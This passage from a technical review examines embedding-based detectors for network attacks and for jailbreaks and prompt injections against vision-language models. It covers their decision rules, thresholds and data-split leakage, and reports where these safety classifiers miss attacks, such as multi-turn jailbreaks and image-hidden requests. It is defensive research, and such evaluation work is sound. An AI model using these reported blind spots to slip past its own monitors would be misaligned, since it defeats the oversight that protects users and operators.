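| Separate | 0°, 30° | 180°, 210° | 0.52 | −1.31 | 0.74 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Separate but crowded | 0°, 3° | 18°, 21° | 0.05 | −0.07 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Mixed | 0°, 180° | 30°, 210° | 2.00 | −1.31 | −0.39 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Mixed and crowded | 0°, 2° | 1°, 3° | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
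| Collapsed classes | 0°, 0° | 180°, 180° | 0.00 | −1.06 | 1.00 | 1 | −0.33 |

In the first row, the benign flow at 0° is 0.52 from the other benign flow and an average of 1.97 from the two malicious ones (2 and 1.93). Its silhouette is therefore (1.97 − 0.52)/1.97 = 0.74.

Alignment doesn't compare distances within a class with distances to the other class, so it looks excellent in the fourth row even though every flow's nearest neighbour has the wrong label. Mildenberger and colleagues found the same problem when SupCon collapsed on imbalanced images. Alignment stayed close to its ideal value of zero, but purity was near 50 percent, which meant the classes were thoroughly mixed. Across all their datasets and methods, purity explained 69 percent of the variation in a linear classifier's accuracy, while alignment and uniformity explained almost none.

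Uniformity and anisotropy don't depend on labels, so they are the same for the separate and the mixed flows. Classes can be well separated even when anisotropy is high, as the second row illustrates. Anisotropy also depends on where the origin lies. Adding the same long vector to every embedding moves the average cosine similarity towards 1 without changing any Euclidean distance.

The silhouette score tends to be higher when each class forms one compact group. Suppose benign traffic forms two tight clusters of equal size at 0° and 180°, with all malicious traffic at 90°. A nearest-neighbour search would make no mistakes, but the benign flows would have a silhouette of only about 0.29. A low score can therefore result from variety within the benign class, even when benign and malicious traffic are well separated.

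Purity depends on how common each class is and how many neighbours are counted. If 1 percent of flows are malicious, randomly placed embeddings have an overall purity of about 98 percent, but the malicious flows alone have a purity of 1 percent. Mildenberger and colleagues count the nearest 5 percent of all embeddings as neighbours. With 1 percent malicious flows, even perfect separation would give those flows a purity of only about 20 percent, because the neighbourhood is five times the size of the malicious class.

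If each class collapses to its own point, alignment, silhouette and purity are all perfect, even though the encoder has erased every difference between attack types. Recomputing silhouette and purity with attack families as labels would reveal this, as would a within-class variance of zero.

### Four pretrained traffic models

*Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues, 2025) measured the embeddings of four publicly released traffic models: YaTC, ET-BERT, NetMamba and netFound. These models learned from unlabelled traffic, mainly by filling in hidden parts of it, so the results concern general-purpose embeddings, not ones trained with SupCon.

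The team left the encoders unchanged and used five datasets. Three came from controlled settings: Crossmarket, with traffic from 215 Android apps; CICIDS2017, a collection of attacks; and CIC-APT-IIoT24, which covers 25 techniques used by advanced attackers. The other two came from working networks, CAIDA from an internet backbone link in California and MAWI from an exchange point in Tokyo.

Across all models and datasets, anisotropy averaged 0.86. NetMamba's embeddings were the most anisotropic, at 0.92 to 0.99, while netFound's ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. In YaTC, one coordinate out of 192 contributed 0.19 to 0.27 of a total similarity of about 0.86. In NetMamba, no coordinate contributed more than 0.03, so the anisotropy involved the whole embedding.

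The embeddings also matched existing labels and expert measurements poorly. Beltiukov and colleagues calculated silhouette scores for the app labels in Crossmarket and the traffic labels in CICIDS2017. Seven of the eight scores were negative, and the highest was only 0.10. They also compared the embeddings with flow statistics that network engineers use, such as duration and packet length. Their similarity index is 1 when two representations differ only in rotation and scale. Its average ranged from 0.03 for ET-BERT to 0.14 for netFound, and was lower on traffic from working networks.

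To test which parts of a packet influence the embedding, the team replaced individual fields in CAIDA flows with other valid values and measured the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings. For comparison, the first row of the table gives the average similarity between different unaltered flows. ET-BERT receives only the payload, which is the content after a packet's headers.

| Replaced part | YaTC | ET-BERT | netFound | NetMamba |
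|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (different flows) | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Sequence and acknowledgement numbers | 0.61 | – | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| TCP window size | 0.67 | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TCP flags | 0.86 | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Payload | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

Changing a flow's sequence numbers, which made up only 5 percent of the input, left its YaTC embedding less similar to the original embedding than to those of other flows, on average. Replacing the payload had an even larger effect on three of the models. An encoder that depends on encrypted payload has learned little about what the flow does. In their conference slides, Beltiukov and colleagues attribute the effect to memorised payload.

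The test doesn't fully support that explanation. Payload made up 75 percent of the input for YaTC and NetMamba and all of it for ET-BERT, so a large change in their embeddings is unsurprising. The CAIDA collection's name also indicates that it contains packet header traces, so it is unclear what payload the models received. The paper's conclusion that all four models are sensitive to payload doesn't fit netFound, whose embedding barely changed.

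A further test varied conditions that can't be seen in any single packet, such as how the sender reacts to congestion and how a router manages its queue. The team generated about 100 flows for each setting in an emulator and trained a linear classifier to recognise the changes. When all conditions changed together, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.97 on netFound's embeddings and 0.62 or less on the others. Average cosine similarity was a poor measure of how well the embeddings captured these changes. When only the competing traffic on the link changed, netFound's similarity stayed almost the same, but the classifier reached an F1 of 0.78.

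Beltiukov and colleagues corrected the crowded geometry by removing the correlations between the coordinates of the frozen embeddings, then trained a single linear layer for 30 epochs, or passes through the data. The most prominent result, a gain of 0.35 in F1, was for NetMamba on Crossmarket, one of twelve combinations of model and dataset. NetMamba gained 0.11 on CICIDS2017, with a standard deviation of 0.27 over five runs, and 0.03 on CIC-APT-IIoT24. The other three models gained between 0.001 and 0.064.

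Anisotropy also did not predict the gains well. On CIC-APT-IIoT24, netFound was the least crowded model and gained the most, 0.053. A simpler explanation for the improvement is that the correction may only have made the classifier easier to train in 30 epochs. If the correction is reversible, it adds no information, because a linear classifier could in principle make the same decisions with the original embedding.

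### netFound's later comparison

All five people behind that study also co-wrote *netFound* (Beltiukov, Guo and colleagues, 2023; since revised), which uses the diagnosed problems to justify its model's design. The revised model splits packets along header field boundaries, adds timing information, and receives neither payload nor IP addresses. The team trained it on traffic from a US university and compared it with five other models.

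The first two columns of the table show averages over four datasets. The third shows the F1 of a linear classifier for the combined network conditions, and the last shows the F1 for recognising attack types in CICIDS2017 with a frozen encoder.

| Model | Anisotropy | Match with expert statistics | Network conditions | CICIDS2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetMamba | 0.96 | 0.042 | 0.62 | 0.915 |
| YaTC | 0.85 | 0.068 | 0.47 | 0.984 |
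| ET-BERT | 0.84 | 0.047 | 0.46 | 0.858 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 0.79 | 0.079 | 0.59 | 0.969 |
| netFound (large) | 0.66 | 0.094 | 0.95 | 0.994 |
| TrafficFormer | 0.64 | 0.082 | 0.57 | 0.992 |

YaTC and ET-BERT have nearly the same anisotropy but very different scores on attacks. NetMamba's embeddings are the most crowded, yet only netFound did better on network conditions. According to the paper, low anisotropy is not an achievement in itself, since random embeddings score 0.00 and contain no information about the traffic.

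The large netFound model has a substantial lead on network conditions, but its developers designed it with this kind of test in mind and acknowledge possible bias. They also did not retrain the model with individual parts removed, so the design, the training data or both could explain the lead. The lead is less consistent on other tasks. With a frozen encoder, TrafficFormer recognised 20 kinds of traffic with an F1 of 0.956, compared with 0.926 for netFound.

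The same measurement on the same released model can vary between papers. ET-BERT's anisotropy on CAIDA was 0.71 in the earlier study and 0.87 in the later one, possibly because of differences in sampling or preprocessing. A small difference between two published values therefore means little.

An embedding can also have good geometry because of a flaw in the data. Crossmarket contains timestamps that are unique to each app. ET-BERT's ten best guesses included the right app 99.8 percent of the time, but only 32.8 percent after researchers removed the field that held the timestamps. An embedding that grouped flows by timestamp could have had nearly perfect purity on the original data.

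### Why two clean clusters on a plot prove little

Papers often plot an embedding in two dimensions, with malicious and benign examples forming separate clouds. Many of these plots come from t-SNE, a method that estimates which points are neighbours in the original space and arranges them on a plane so that neighbours stay close. Some distortion is unavoidable because at most three points on a plane can all be the same distance from one another, while a 32-dimensional space allows 33.

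Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE can recover well-separated clusters. But a cluster on a plot may not exist in the embedding. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which nearly equal distances produce two distinct clusters. In another, a single deliberately placed point makes two real clusters appear as one shapeless cloud. In the last, a third of the data are outliers, but the plot shows only two neat clusters. This is a particular problem for security, because an unfamiliar attack may be such an outlier.

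An accurate plot can also mislead. If it shows training examples, separate clouds may mean only that the encoder has fitted their labels, as the theory of collapse predicts. Even if it shows new examples, a reader can't judge small error rates from it. If 100 of 10,000 benign points lie inside the malicious cloud, they are easy to overlook, but they could amount to a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

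A plot can still help an analyst find strange groups to investigate. As evidence of separation, researchers should report measurements from the full embedding, on examples that the encoder did not train on:

- nearest-neighbour purity for each attack family and for benign traffic, next to the value expected by chance
- the range of distances within each family, between families and to the nearest benign examples
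- the same distances for attack families that were absent from training
- the results for the raw measurements and for an untrained encoder, with the variation over several training runs

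## Turning distances into alarms

To raise alarms, a detector needs an embedding, a decision rule that turns the position of a new input into one number, and a threshold for that number. Two detectors with the same encoder can classify the same input differently because their decision rules are based on different assumptions about the shapes of the classes.

### Four decision rules

Let z be the embedding of a new input, and let a higher score s mean that the input looks more malicious. The nearest-prototype rule compares the distance to the nearest benign prototype bⱼ with the distance to the nearest malicious prototype mₖ:

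s = minⱼ d(z, bⱼ) − minₖ d(z, mₖ)

This suits classes made of round clusters of similar width, because the rule ignores how far each cluster spreads. The nearest-neighbour rule keeps the training examples themselves and counts labels:

s = (malicious examples among the k nearest) / k

It assumes nothing about the shape of a class, but it needs stored examples in every region where new inputs may land. The score also depends on how many examples of each class the detector stores.

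The Mahalanobis rule allows for the spread of each cluster. For a cluster with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the cluster extends in each direction, the distance is

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ))

and the score is the distance to the benign cluster minus the distance to the malicious one. The formula is the same as for a learned matrix M, except that M now comes from the measured spread of the data. The rule suits clusters shaped like ellipsoids. Finally, a linear classifier learns weights w and an offset b from labelled examples and computes s = w·z + b, which assumes that one flat boundary can separate the classes.

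Suppose the benign cluster is centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the malicious cluster is centred at (6, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. A new input maps to (4, 0).

- Nearest prototype: the input is 4 from the benign centre and 2 from the malicious one, so it counts as malicious.
- Mahalanobis: the distances are 4/3 = 1.33 and 2/1 = 2, so it counts as benign.
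- Nearest neighbours: with equal numbers of stored examples, about half of the neighbours are malicious. With nine benign examples for every four malicious ones, the share is about 30 percent.
- Linear classifier: the boundary that makes the fewest errors on equal classes passes almost exactly through this point.

If both clusters are Gaussian, the input is about equally likely under either. The Mahalanobis rule favours the benign cluster because it ignores the fact that a wider cluster spreads its examples more thinly over a larger area.

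### New or malicious?

Like CLAD and CLAN, a detector can also use a novelty score, which measures only an input's distance from benign examples. A contrastive score subtracts the input's distance to known attacks from its distance to benign examples, as the rules above do. The table compares the two scores on three inputs equally far from the benign examples.

| Input | Distance to benign | Distance to known attacks | Novelty score | Contrastive score |
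|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question on a new subject | 5 | 9 | 5 | −4 |
| Variant of a known attack | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| New kind of attack | 5 | 9 | 5 | −4 |

A novelty detector has to flag all three inputs or none. A contrastive detector separates the first two, but it lets the new kind of attack through along with the harmless question.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li et al., 2026) tested how well novelty scoring works on unfamiliar benign inputs, using JailDAM, an earlier detector for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. JailDAM trains an autoencoder on benign inputs and treats a high reconstruction error as a sign of attack. After training on general questions about images, it distinguished attacks from other questions in the same benchmark with a ROC-AUC of 0.913.

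Hua and colleagues then added questions about medical images and plain text instructions to the benign test data, without retraining. ROC-AUC fell to 0.706, and precision fell from 94.9 to 56.9 percent. The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for the familiar questions, 0.158 for the attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions, so the medical questions looked slightly more suspicious than the attacks. Adding benign examples would have lowered precision somewhat anyway by creating more chances for false alarms, but ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the proportions of the two classes.

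The original test was also too easy. Hua and colleagues reached a ROC-AUC of 0.994 on it, with no further training, by measuring the Mahalanobis distance from 414 benign examples in a model's internal states. But the benign examples all came from one benchmark, so a detector could succeed just by recognising that benchmark.

### A projection for contrastive scoring

For their own method, Hua and colleagues use the internal state of the vision-language model at the last token of the input, before the model starts to answer. It works as follows:

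1. Choose a layer. Hua and colleagues ran 100 pairs of nearly identical prompts through the model, such as one about sniping bargains on a shopping site and one about sniping a person there. They ranked the layers by how clearly the harmless and harmful versions separated. In LLaVA, which has 32 layers, layers 14 to 16 ranked highest.
2. Train a small network, the projection, to compress the state at that layer from 4,096 numbers to 256.
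3. Compute a contrastive score from the compressed state.
4. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold chosen on a reserved part of the training data.

The projection's loss is L_dataset + 5·L_sep. For compressed states z, class averages μ and margins m₁ and m₂, the two parts are

L_sep = max(0, m₁ − d(μ_benign, μ_malicious))

L_dataset = Σ_same d(zᵢ, zⱼ) + Σ_different max(0, m₂ − d(zᵢ, zⱼ))

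where the first sum covers pairs from the same dataset and the second covers pairs from different datasets. L_sep pushes the two class averages apart. L_dataset gathers each dataset and keeps the datasets separate, even when both are benign, which protects the variety of the benign class from collapse. When Hua and colleagues removed L_dataset, the ROC-AUC of one of their scores fell from 0.988 to 0.924. Without L_sep it fell to 0.906.

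L_dataset also trains the network to recognise where an example came from. Every training dataset was either entirely benign or entirely malicious, so recognising the source is enough to get every training label right.

Hua and colleagues propose two scores. Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) fits a separate Gaussian to each dataset and subtracts the distance to the nearest malicious Gaussian from the distance to the nearest benign one. K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD) subtracts the distance to the 50th nearest malicious example from the distance to the 50th nearest benign example. MCD depends more on the projection, because a covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million separate entries and the training set has only 2,000 examples. In LLaVA, the projection raised ROC-AUC from 0.950 to 0.986 for MCD and from 0.961 to 0.977 for KCD. In a second model, InternVL3,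 it raised MCD's ROC-AUC from 0.810 to 0.950.

Almost all the test data came from datasets not used in training. The exception was a collection of jailbreaks that supplied two kinds of attack for training and a third, FigStep, for the test. FigStep hides the harmful request in a picture of text. The table shows results on LLaVA, with KCD and MCD averaged over 20 training runs.

| Detector | Attacks caught (%) | FPR (%) | ROC-AUC |
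|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM (novelty) | 70.6 | 27.1 | 0.789 |
| JailDAM with a contrastive score | 93.4 | 24.4 | 0.915 |
| HiddenDetect | 79.9 | 16.8 | 0.901 |
| KCD | 94.1 | 10.1 | 0.977 |
| MCD | 97.2 | 15.2 | 0.986 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison between novelty and contrastive scoring. The second detector uses the same kind of input features as the first but adds an autoencoder trained on attacks. Its ranking is much better, but at the chosen thresholds almost all of the benefit came from catching more attacks, and the false alarms that motivated the change hardly decreased.

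Hua and colleagues justify contrastive scoring with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. By this lemma, the test that catches the most attacks at a given FPR compares the likelihood ratio, p(z | malicious) / p(z | benign), with a threshold. A novelty score estimates only the denominator. The argument supports using both classes, but MCD and KCD only approximate the ratio. MCD leaves out the size of each cluster, an omission that changed the verdict in the example above. KCD uses the difference between two distances, although their ratio would follow from the theory. Distances of 0.2 and 0.1 have the same difference as 1.1 and 1.0, but the first pair is much stronger evidence of an attack.

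More importantly, the numerator is based on known attacks. Hua and colleagues also tested the detector on jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, each of which seems harmless. With no such examples in training, it classified only 11.2 percent of them correctly. Performance rose sharply after they added five to ten examples, so the method adapts quickly once somebody has noticed the new attack.

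### Neighbours in many layers

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, do without a learned projection and without choosing a single layer. Their detector finds the k nearest stored examples in each of a range of layers R and averages the malicious share:

s = (1/|R|) Σ_{l∈R} (malicious examples among the k nearest in layer l) / k

In some settings, the states are first compressed with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation and uses no labels. One configuration uses k = 3 and 17 layers, so its score is the share of malicious labels among 51 votes. Every input has nearest neighbours, however distant, so the score can't show that an input is unlike any stored example.

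Azov and colleagues stored about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples, including jailbreaks and prompt injections in text and images. They compared SALLIE with KCD on three small vision-language models using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of attacks caught and the share of benign inputs passed. SALLIE scored higher on all three, with 0.854 against 0.800 on Gemma-3, 0.875 against 0.871 on Phi-3.5 and 0.675 against 0.536 on SmolVLM2. GPT-4.1 mini, a general-purpose language model, scored 0.936 when simply asked whether each input was an attack, but it has to generate an answer every time.

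KCD's results also varied with the random starting point of the projection. On text with Gemma-3, three training runs gave F1 scores of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32. Hua and colleagues had also seen high variance and expected it to shrink with more training data. Azov and colleagues still found high variance with several times as much data, although they were testing their own reimplementation of a competing method. SALLIE doesn't have this randomness because it involves no training.

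### Prototypes in place of a classifier

The detector by Qiu and Li, called JDPI, needs no access to a host model's internal states. It uses a separate sentence encoder, fine-tuned with the CoSENT loss, and 4 to 12 prototypes for each class. For cosine distances d_h to the nearest harmful prototype and d_b to the nearest benign one, the score is

p = exp(−d_h/T) / [exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T)]

JDPI flags an input if p is at least τ, which rearranges to d_b − d_h ≥ T·log(τ/(1 − τ)). The temperature T and the threshold τ therefore together set one cut-off on d_b − d_h, and neither affects how the detector ranks inputs.

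Qiu and Li compared this rule with a linear classifier on the same embeddings. The table shows the results when the training and test data came from the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, linear (%) | Accuracy, JDPI (%) | ROC-AUC, linear | ROC-AUC, JDPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 94.4 | 94.1 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| WildJailbreak | 95.5 | 95.2 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| BeaverTails | 82.2 | 80.5 | 0.894 | 0.877 |
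| TomGibbs | 95.3 | 89.7 | 0.958 | 0.964 |

The near-tie on the first two benchmarks is probably due to the embedding. On WildGuardMix, the silhouette score for harmful and benign prompts was 0.91, close to the maximum of 1, at which each class collapses to a single point. When both classes form tight groups, most sensible rules put the boundary in the gap between them. With one prototype per class, the nearest-prototype rule also has a flat boundary, as a linear classifier does, and the two centres determine its direction.

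A further experiment supports this explanation. Qiu and Li continued training on WildGuardMix to separate clusters within the harmful class. This raised the silhouette score among the harmful clusters from 0.22 to 0.89 but lowered the score between harmful and benign prompts to 0.47. JDPI's ROC-AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.961, while the linear classifier's fell only from 0.987 to 0.979. A trained classifier can give more weight to the directions that still separate the classes, whereas distances to prototypes depend on every direction.

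Qiu and Li then trained on each benchmark and tested on each of the other three, without adapting anything. The table gives the equally weighted averages over all 12 transfers.

| Average over 12 transfers | Linear classifier | JDPI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 70.33 | 71.92 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.764 | 0.769 |
| FNR (%) | 16.7 | 26.1 |
| FPR (%) | 47.3 | 32.6 |

JDPI was 1.59 percentage points more accurate on average and did better on eight of the 12 transfers. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share some prompts, so the two transfers between them are not fully independent tests. Without those two transfers, its average lead is 1.92 points.

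Nearly 90 percent of the gain comes from the three transfers that start from TomGibbs, by far the smallest benchmark. Over the other nine, the average lead is only 0.2 points. On the TomGibbs transfers, the two methods differ mainly in their thresholds. When trained on TomGibbs and tested on WildGuardMix, the linear classifier flagged 82 percent of benign prompts and missed 8 percent of harmful ones, while JDPI flagged 35 percent and missed about 32 percent. JDPI's accuracy was 9.6 points higher, but its ROC-AUC was only 0.024 higher, so a stricter threshold would probably have given the linear classifier much of that improvement. With one training run per benchmark and a difference of 0.005 in average ROC-AUC, the experiment does not show that prototypes rank unfamiliar inputs better.

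### When attacks are rare

Most of these tests used roughly equal numbers of benign and malicious inputs. Real traffic is mostly benign, so a larger share of alarms are false. Suppose 1,000,000 flows include 100 attacks, and a detector catches 99 percent of attacks with an FPR of 1 percent. It raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, which are 1 percent of the 999,900 benign flows. Of the 10,098 alarms, 0.98 percent are real.

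In general, if a share π of the inputs are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)·FPR]

For the same flows and the same detection rate, a lower FPR has these effects:

| FPR | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

A higher detection rate can't compensate, because catching all 100 attacks adds only one true alarm. Axelsson concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, and that the required rate may be unattainably low. The same arithmetic applies to prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a detector with KCD's error rates on LLaVA would raise more than 100 false alarms for every true one.

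Such low rates are also hard to verify. In one configuration, SALLIE raised no false alarms on 460 benign inputs with images. Azov and colleagues calculate that this result is compatible with an FPR of up to 0.8 percent, which would mean about 8,000 false alarms per million benign inputs. By the same calculation, showing that the FPR is below 0.01 percent would take about 37,000 benign examples with no false alarms.

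### Why a threshold fails somewhere else

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but the error rates at a fixed threshold also depend on their values. Suppose that benign scores in one environment are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attack scores have mean 5 and the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1 percent and catches 99.6 percent of attacks. If all scores are 1 higher in another environment, the ROC-AUC is still above 0.999, but the FPR rises to 9 percent. If they are instead 2 lower than in the first environment, there are almost no false alarms, but the detector misses a quarter of the attacks.

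Distances can shift when, for example, benign users start asking about new subjects and their inputs land farther from the stored examples. A contrastive score cancels out any change that adds the same amount to the distances from benign examples and from known attacks, but it doesn't protect against benign inputs that move towards the known attacks.

Azov and colleagues provide direct evidence. They set every threshold so that no more than 0.1 percent of the benign validation examples raised an alarm, then tested on other datasets. The table shows the FPR they actually obtained, in percent:

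| Model and input | SALLIE | KCD (mean of three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, text | 6.0 | 4 |
| Gemma-3, images | 0.0 | 34 |
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.5 | 32 |
| Phi-3.5, images | 10.7 | 9 |
| SmolVLM2, text | 0.2 | 7 |
| SmolVLM2, images | 0.0 | 1 |

The validation data help explain the failures. About 98 percent of the benign validation texts were exam questions from MMLU, while the benign test texts came from three other sources. With Gemma-3, SALLIE flagged 11 percent of the benign texts from one source, 7 percent from another and none from the third, a set of hotel reviews. The image validation set had only 1,000 benign examples, so a false-alarm limit of 0.1 percent allowed one false alarm, and one or two unusual examples determined the threshold.

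A threshold can also fail when the host model changes. Azov and colleagues first used one threshold, 0.90, for images in all models. On Phi-3.5 this gave an F1 of 0.50, which corresponds to catching about a third of the attacks. When they lowered the threshold to 0.68 and changed nothing else, SALLIE caught 630 of 646 attacks with no false alarms, and F1 rose to 0.99. SALLIE had already ranked the images almost perfectly, but the old threshold was too high. On Gemma-4, which they had not used to choose the other settings, a new threshold raised F1 on images from 0.68 to 0.98.

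Changing the unit of analysis has a similar effect. TomGibbs contains conversations in which the user spreads an attack over several messages. Qiu and Li chose their thresholds on complete prompts, then replayed 896 conversations message by message and counted a conversation as blocked if any message triggered an alarm. The linear classifier flagged every conversation, so its accuracy of 63.4 percent is the share of conversations that were harmful. JDPI reached an accuracy of 89.3 percent when it scored the accumulated messages, with an FPR of 22.0 percent and an FNR of 4.2 percent. It flagged none of the ordinary benign conversations but 45 percent of the benign conversations that used toxic vocabulary.

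This contrast also depends on the thresholds. Qiu and Li tested the encoder at six stages of training, and the figures above come from the last. At the first stage, which they used for the other benchmarks, JDPI flagged every conversation too, with a threshold of 0.25 rather than the final 0.60. The linear classifier flagged everything at five of the six stages, but at the other it reached 87.6 percent with the accumulated messages, ahead of JDPI's 83.5. Blocking a conversation after a single alarm makes any threshold error worse. If each harmless message has an independent 1 percent chance of triggering an alarm, a harmless conversation of ten messages has a 9.6 percent chance of being blocked.

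A detector's operator can reset the threshold without collecting any attacks, by scoring a large sample of benign inputs from the new environment and choosing the value that only the permitted share exceeds. The sample has to be free of hidden attacks, and it can't be used to estimate how many attacks the new threshold will miss. A suitable threshold doesn't always exist. On text with SmolVLM2, Azov and colleagues found no threshold that met the 0.1 percent limit when they kept the other settings from the larger models. With Gemma-3, F1 on images was still 0.71 after they reset the threshold, and it rose to 0.83 only when they also searched over the layers and the number of neighbours. Even then, the detector missed all 140 image attacks from one of the three sources, though it missed only 1 percent of those from another.

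## Testing in an environment the embedding has not seen

Azov and colleagues found SALLIE's false alarms on text by testing it on benign texts from new sources. If they had instead used more of the exam questions on which they chose the threshold, the detector would have looked almost flawless. How researchers split their data into training and test sets therefore limits which failures a test can reveal.

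### How to set up the test

A test should imitate the change that the detector will meet in use. The procedure is:

1. Name the environment that will change, such as the network or the malware family.
2. Leave at least one whole environment of that kind out of training, and don't use it to choose any settings.
3. Keep examples with a common origin on the same side of the split. This applies to packets of one flow, near-copies of one program and rewordings of one prompt.
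4. Choose the threshold on other data and don't touch it afterwards.
5. Train the final classifier twice, once on a frozen encoder and once while fine-tuning the encoder.
6. Run a simple method on the same split, such as decision trees or a nearest-neighbour search on the raw measurements.
7. Report the result for each left-out environment separately, next to the result on familiar data.

The second step depends on the change in question:

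| What will change | What to leave out of training |
|---|---|
| Time | Everything recorded after a chosen date |
| Network | All traffic from one network, benign and malicious |
| Family | Every example of a family, under all of its names |
| Dataset | One whole dataset |
| Host model | All internal states or trajectories from one language model |

Choosing the threshold on the test data would hide any shift in the scores. The frozen condition measures the embedding itself, and comparing the encoder with the simple method shows whether it was worth training. Each split tests only one change, so leaving out an attack family doesn't show how well the detector would work on another network.

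### Packets of one flow on both sides of the split

*The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of a bad split. It covers traffic classification in general, mostly recognising applications and websites, rather than attack detection. In its hardest task, a classifier has to identify which of 120 websites a single encrypted packet belongs to. Published models had reached up to 98 percent accuracy on tasks of this kind.

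Earlier work on single packets split the packets at random, so packets from the same flow ended up in both the training and the test data. This matters because TCP, the protocol behind these connections, puts numbers in each packet that can link it to its flow. Each computer starts a connection at a random number out of about four billion and counts up as it sends bytes. Every packet carries the sender's current number and an acknowledgement of the other side's number, and many also carry a timestamp.

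Suppose the packet sequence numbers in a visit to one website start at 3,100,000,000, and a training packet numbered 3,100,002,920 is labelled with that website. A test packet numbered 3,100,005,840 almost certainly comes from the same connection, so a model can copy the training packet's label without having learned anything about the website. In real use, this fails because every new connection starts at a new random number.

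Zhao and colleagues compared the random split with one that keeps all packets of a flow together. The table gives accuracy in percent on the 120 websites. Pcap-Encoder is their own model, which they trained to answer questions about packet headers.

| Model | Random packets, fine-tuned | Random packets, frozen | Whole flows, fine-tuned | Whole flows, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4 | 17.5 | 28.0 | 10.9 |
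| YaTC | 98.2 | 26.8 | 36.6 | 15.5 |
| NetMamba | 97.4 | 13.5 | 40.7 | 8.8 |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0 | 53.3 | 43.7 | 29.7 |
| netFound | 71.0 | 10.8 | 39.9 | 1.9 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

When no flow was split between the training and test sets, the five older models reached only 28 to 44 percent with fine-tuning and less than 30 percent with frozen encoders. The second column shows that most of these encoders could barely use the leak before fine-tuning.

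Further experiments on ET-BERT confirm the cause. When Zhao and colleagues took the model trained on the random-packet split and randomised the sequence numbers, acknowledgements and timestamps in the test packets, accuracy fell from 97.4 to 19.5 percent. When they also removed these fields from the training packets, accuracy reached 52.2 percent, far above the 28.0 percent on the whole-flow split. They suspect that other leaks explain the gap. Scarcer training data may also contribute, because for the whole-flow split they reduced every website's data to the amount available for the rarest one, and in a related test ET-BERT did better without that reduction. A version of ET-BERT that started from random weights scored 97.1 percent on the random-packet split, so self-supervised training had contributed almost nothing to the well-known result.

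The leak also makes the websites look well separated in the embedding. After fine-tuning, 97 percent of packets had five nearest neighbours that all came from the right website. Nearest-neighbour purity is therefore no more reliable than accuracy if the split is wrong.

Decision trees trained on hand-picked header fields did better than any of the neural models. When no flow appeared in both the training and test data, three tree methods had a macro F1 of 78 to 82 percent, against 69 percent for the fine-tuned Pcap-Encoder. But the trees could use IP addresses, which the five older models hide or leave out. Without addresses, the trees' F1 fell to between 39 and 41 percent, about the same as the best of the five, which reached 39 percent after fine-tuning. The trees took far less time to train.

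The models did poorly partly because one encrypted packet contains little information. When they classified whole flows, with no flow in both the training and test sets, fine-tuned netFound identified the right website 90.8 percent of the time and the other four older models 55 to 78 percent. With frozen encoders, the same five scored 17 to 46 percent. Fine-tuned models can therefore do well in a clean test, but the embeddings are much less useful when the encoder hasn't been trained on labels for the task.

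One of the tasks is to separate the packets of ten malicious programs from those of ten benign ones. Every frozen encoder did this with 97.6 to 100 percent accuracy, even when no flow was split between the training and test data. Encoders that could hardly tell websites apart also did well, which suggests that the dataset is easy. All twenty programs were also in the training data, so the result doesn't show that the encoders would recognise traffic from unfamiliar malware. Splitting the data by flow removes a leak, but the programs, websites and recording conditions are still the same in training and testing.

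### Leaving out one dataset of prompts at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied malicious prompts and changed the whole dataset between training and testing. It used about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47 percent of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails or tool results, and attempts to extract a password. Two of the datasets use the same password game, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17.

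The detector is a probe, a linear classifier on the internal state of a host model at the last token of the user's message. It isn't a metric-learning method, but it faces the same problem as any rule that works on a frozen embedding. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin trained the probe on 16 datasets, tested it on the seventeenth, and repeated this until every dataset had been the test set once. The comparison was ordinary cross-validation, in which each fifth of the shuffled prompts takes a turn as the test set. The table gives the ROC-AUC over all prompts together:

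| Host model | Shuffled prompts | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

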